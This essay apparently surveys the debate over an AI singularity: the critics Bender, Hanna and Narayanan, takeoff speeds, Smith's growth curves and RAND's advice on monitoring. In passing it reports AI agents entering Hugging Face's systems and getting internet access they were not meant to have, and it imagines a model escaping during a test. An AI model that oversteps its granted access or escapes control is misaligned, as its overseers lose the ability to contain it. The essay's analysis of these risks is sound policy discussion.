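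A belief can resemble a religion and still be true, so a more useful test is whether believers accept evidence against it. They differ on this. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario and reported that AI was progressing more slowly than they had predicted. Almost any event can be read as confirming Altman's singularity, so Floridi's description fits it better. Floridi's comparison with the butterfly is less apt now, because the possibility of AI speeding up its own development has become much closer to the illness.

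In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call "AI" a marketing term. They argue that people who promise superintelligence will save the world and people who fear it will end the world both advertise the product, because both say it is enormously powerful. Meanwhile, they say, the public hears less about the harm that existing systems do, such as surveillance, the use of artists' work without permission and the poor treatment of the workers who label data.

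Critics point to the commercial interests behind talk of a singularity. Dengel notes that Altman, who says we are in the singularity, is also a businessman whose company plans to list its shares, and that such statements "shape expectations, attract investment". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic in the week its shares were due to start trading, when it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He adds that Anthropic both commissioned and partly redacted the METR report.

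Politicians use this language too. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI should be called "super intelligence", and that whoever won it would win. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such terms distort how people understand computer systems and lead lawmakers to worry about the wrong things.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks predictions can direct people's behavior as well as attract money. The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets* presents her argument that a powerful person's prediction is a command disguised as a description. Suppose a software company announces that AI will do all accounting within two years. If employers obey the prediction by no longer training accountants, it will come true partly because they have nobody to hire two years later and have to buy the software.

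However, a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a claim is false, and some of the people making this one have acted against their own interests. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Coxon wrote that the fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives toned it down for the press. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff sincerely believed AI could kill everyone. Their sincerity doesn't make them right, but Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as advertising.

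Williams rejects the comparison with Elizabeth Holmes, whose company sold blood tests that didn't work, because AI demonstrably works in many fields. Bender and Hanna argue that companies profit from grand talk and that there is little substance behind it. The first claim is still true, and faster progress gives companies more reason to talk that way. The second has become much weaker, since a correct mathematical proof is correct even if it helps a company's share price.

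### Does adoption set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that talk of a singularity rests on the wrong model of how technology changes the world. By "normal" they mean that people decide what AI is used for and that its effects arrive slowly. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

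Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI changes the economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, people and organisations choose to use them, and the products spread through the economy as employers retrain staff and reorganise work. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster research speeds up only the first. They therefore expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. Because they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, they see no need to imagine a world beyond the one they describe. They write that people in the early Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial society, but would have wasted their time trying to predict computers.

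Medicine provides some support. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Yet it has hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton's mistaken 2016 forecast about them, which he has withdrawn. Software development is a better test because AI has advanced so far in it. In a September 2026 comment, Narayanan wrote that many companies now have AI write practically all their code. They release software moderately faster and still need their engineers, and it is unclear whether customers are better off.

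Narayanan expects a similar limit wherever AI has to learn a job by doing it. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only inside real organisations doing real work. An agent that books travel, for example, has to encounter real travellers' strange requests. Ajeya Cotra asked what would happen if skills learned where data is plentiful carried over to such jobs. An agent might then be able to handle most of the strange requests from the start, and the speed limit would be much higher. In the language models of 2026, skills carry over well in some areas and badly in others, so this dispute is still open.

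Another objection is that AI can affect people who haven't adopted it. Hugging Face didn't choose to let OpenAI's agents into its systems. If a model escapes during an internal test or helps somebody design a virus, the damage won't depend on companies retraining their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability differs from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. They say people control how much power a system gets, for example by refusing it access to the internet or a company's bank account. But OpenAI's agents got internet access when they were supposed to have none, so this control is less reliable than the argument requires.

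Some readers also doubt that the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe should be called normal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan has described heads of companies handing most or all of their big decisions to AI, which doesn't sound normal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) concede that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. They say their central claim is only that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. They conclude that people needn't "fret as much about the speed of capability development", even if AI begins to improve itself.

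That conclusion has become harder to maintain, and Narayanan's later statements are more guarded. In *AGI is not a milestone*, he and Kapoor had already admitted they could be wrong about self-improvement and called for early warning systems to detect it. In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one. Narayanan said he wasn't losing sleep over it, because no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

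In his September comment, he warned readers not to confuse handing tasks to AI with automating the whole research process, or faster research with an intelligence explosion. But he also wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could destroy the balance that keeps humans in charge. Although he is one of the best-known critics of singularity talk, he now wants governments to watch for this loop, the process that is supposed to cause a singularity. He considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used in training.

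The claim that society adopts technology slowly never depended on research being slow, and evidence from hospitals and software companies still supports it. The advice to worry less about the speed of research is easier to challenge, because it assumes that people will keep control of AI while it is still in the laboratory.

### Superhuman with or without an explosion

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite starting point. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) thinks that whether an explosion is coming may be the wrong thing to argue about, because AI will become vastly superhuman either way. He writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent it. In his summary of the dispute,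 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each further step costs more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. METR and Patel give reasons to expect an explosion or something close to it.

Two of the curves for the growth exponent p illustrate his point. With p = 1.2, capability grows faster than exponentially and reaches about 3,000 times its starting value in four years. With p = 1, growth is only exponential, but capability still reaches the same level in eight years. Anyone who fears what AI could do at that level should be worried in both cases, because a proof that p can't exceed 1 would only push the expected date back by four years.

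Smith's argument therefore implies that people who campaign only against an explosion could succeed and still face machines they can't control, and that those who refute the explosion may relax too soon. The argument gets stronger as AI improves, but it depends on steady growth continuing for long enough. If the improvements ran out first, an explosion might be the only way to reach vastly superhuman AI, and it would matter a great deal whether one was coming.

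The main reply is that four years can matter a great deal. Capability takes one year to rise from about 100 times its starting value to about 3,000 times on the runaway curve, and three and a half years on the exponential curve. Suppose the lower level brings the first serious accidents, and a government then needs three years to pass a law and train inspectors. The inspectors would start work about six months before AI reaches the higher level if growth is exponential, but two years after it if growth is runaway.

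Researchers have debated this as a question of takeoff speed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the world economy now doubles about every 25 years. Paul Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any past economic growth, but it would give people several years of unmistakable warning. Yudkowsky expects a more abrupt change that might come without warning.

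Governments have to choose policies before they know who is right. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a paper in which the research organisation RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about how a takeoff would unfold is unknown. The measures include ways to monitor AI developers at home and abroad, technology for verifying international agreements, and emergency plans. Smith could fairly point out that most of these would be useful at any speed, but how soon a government needs them depends on how quickly AI could improve.
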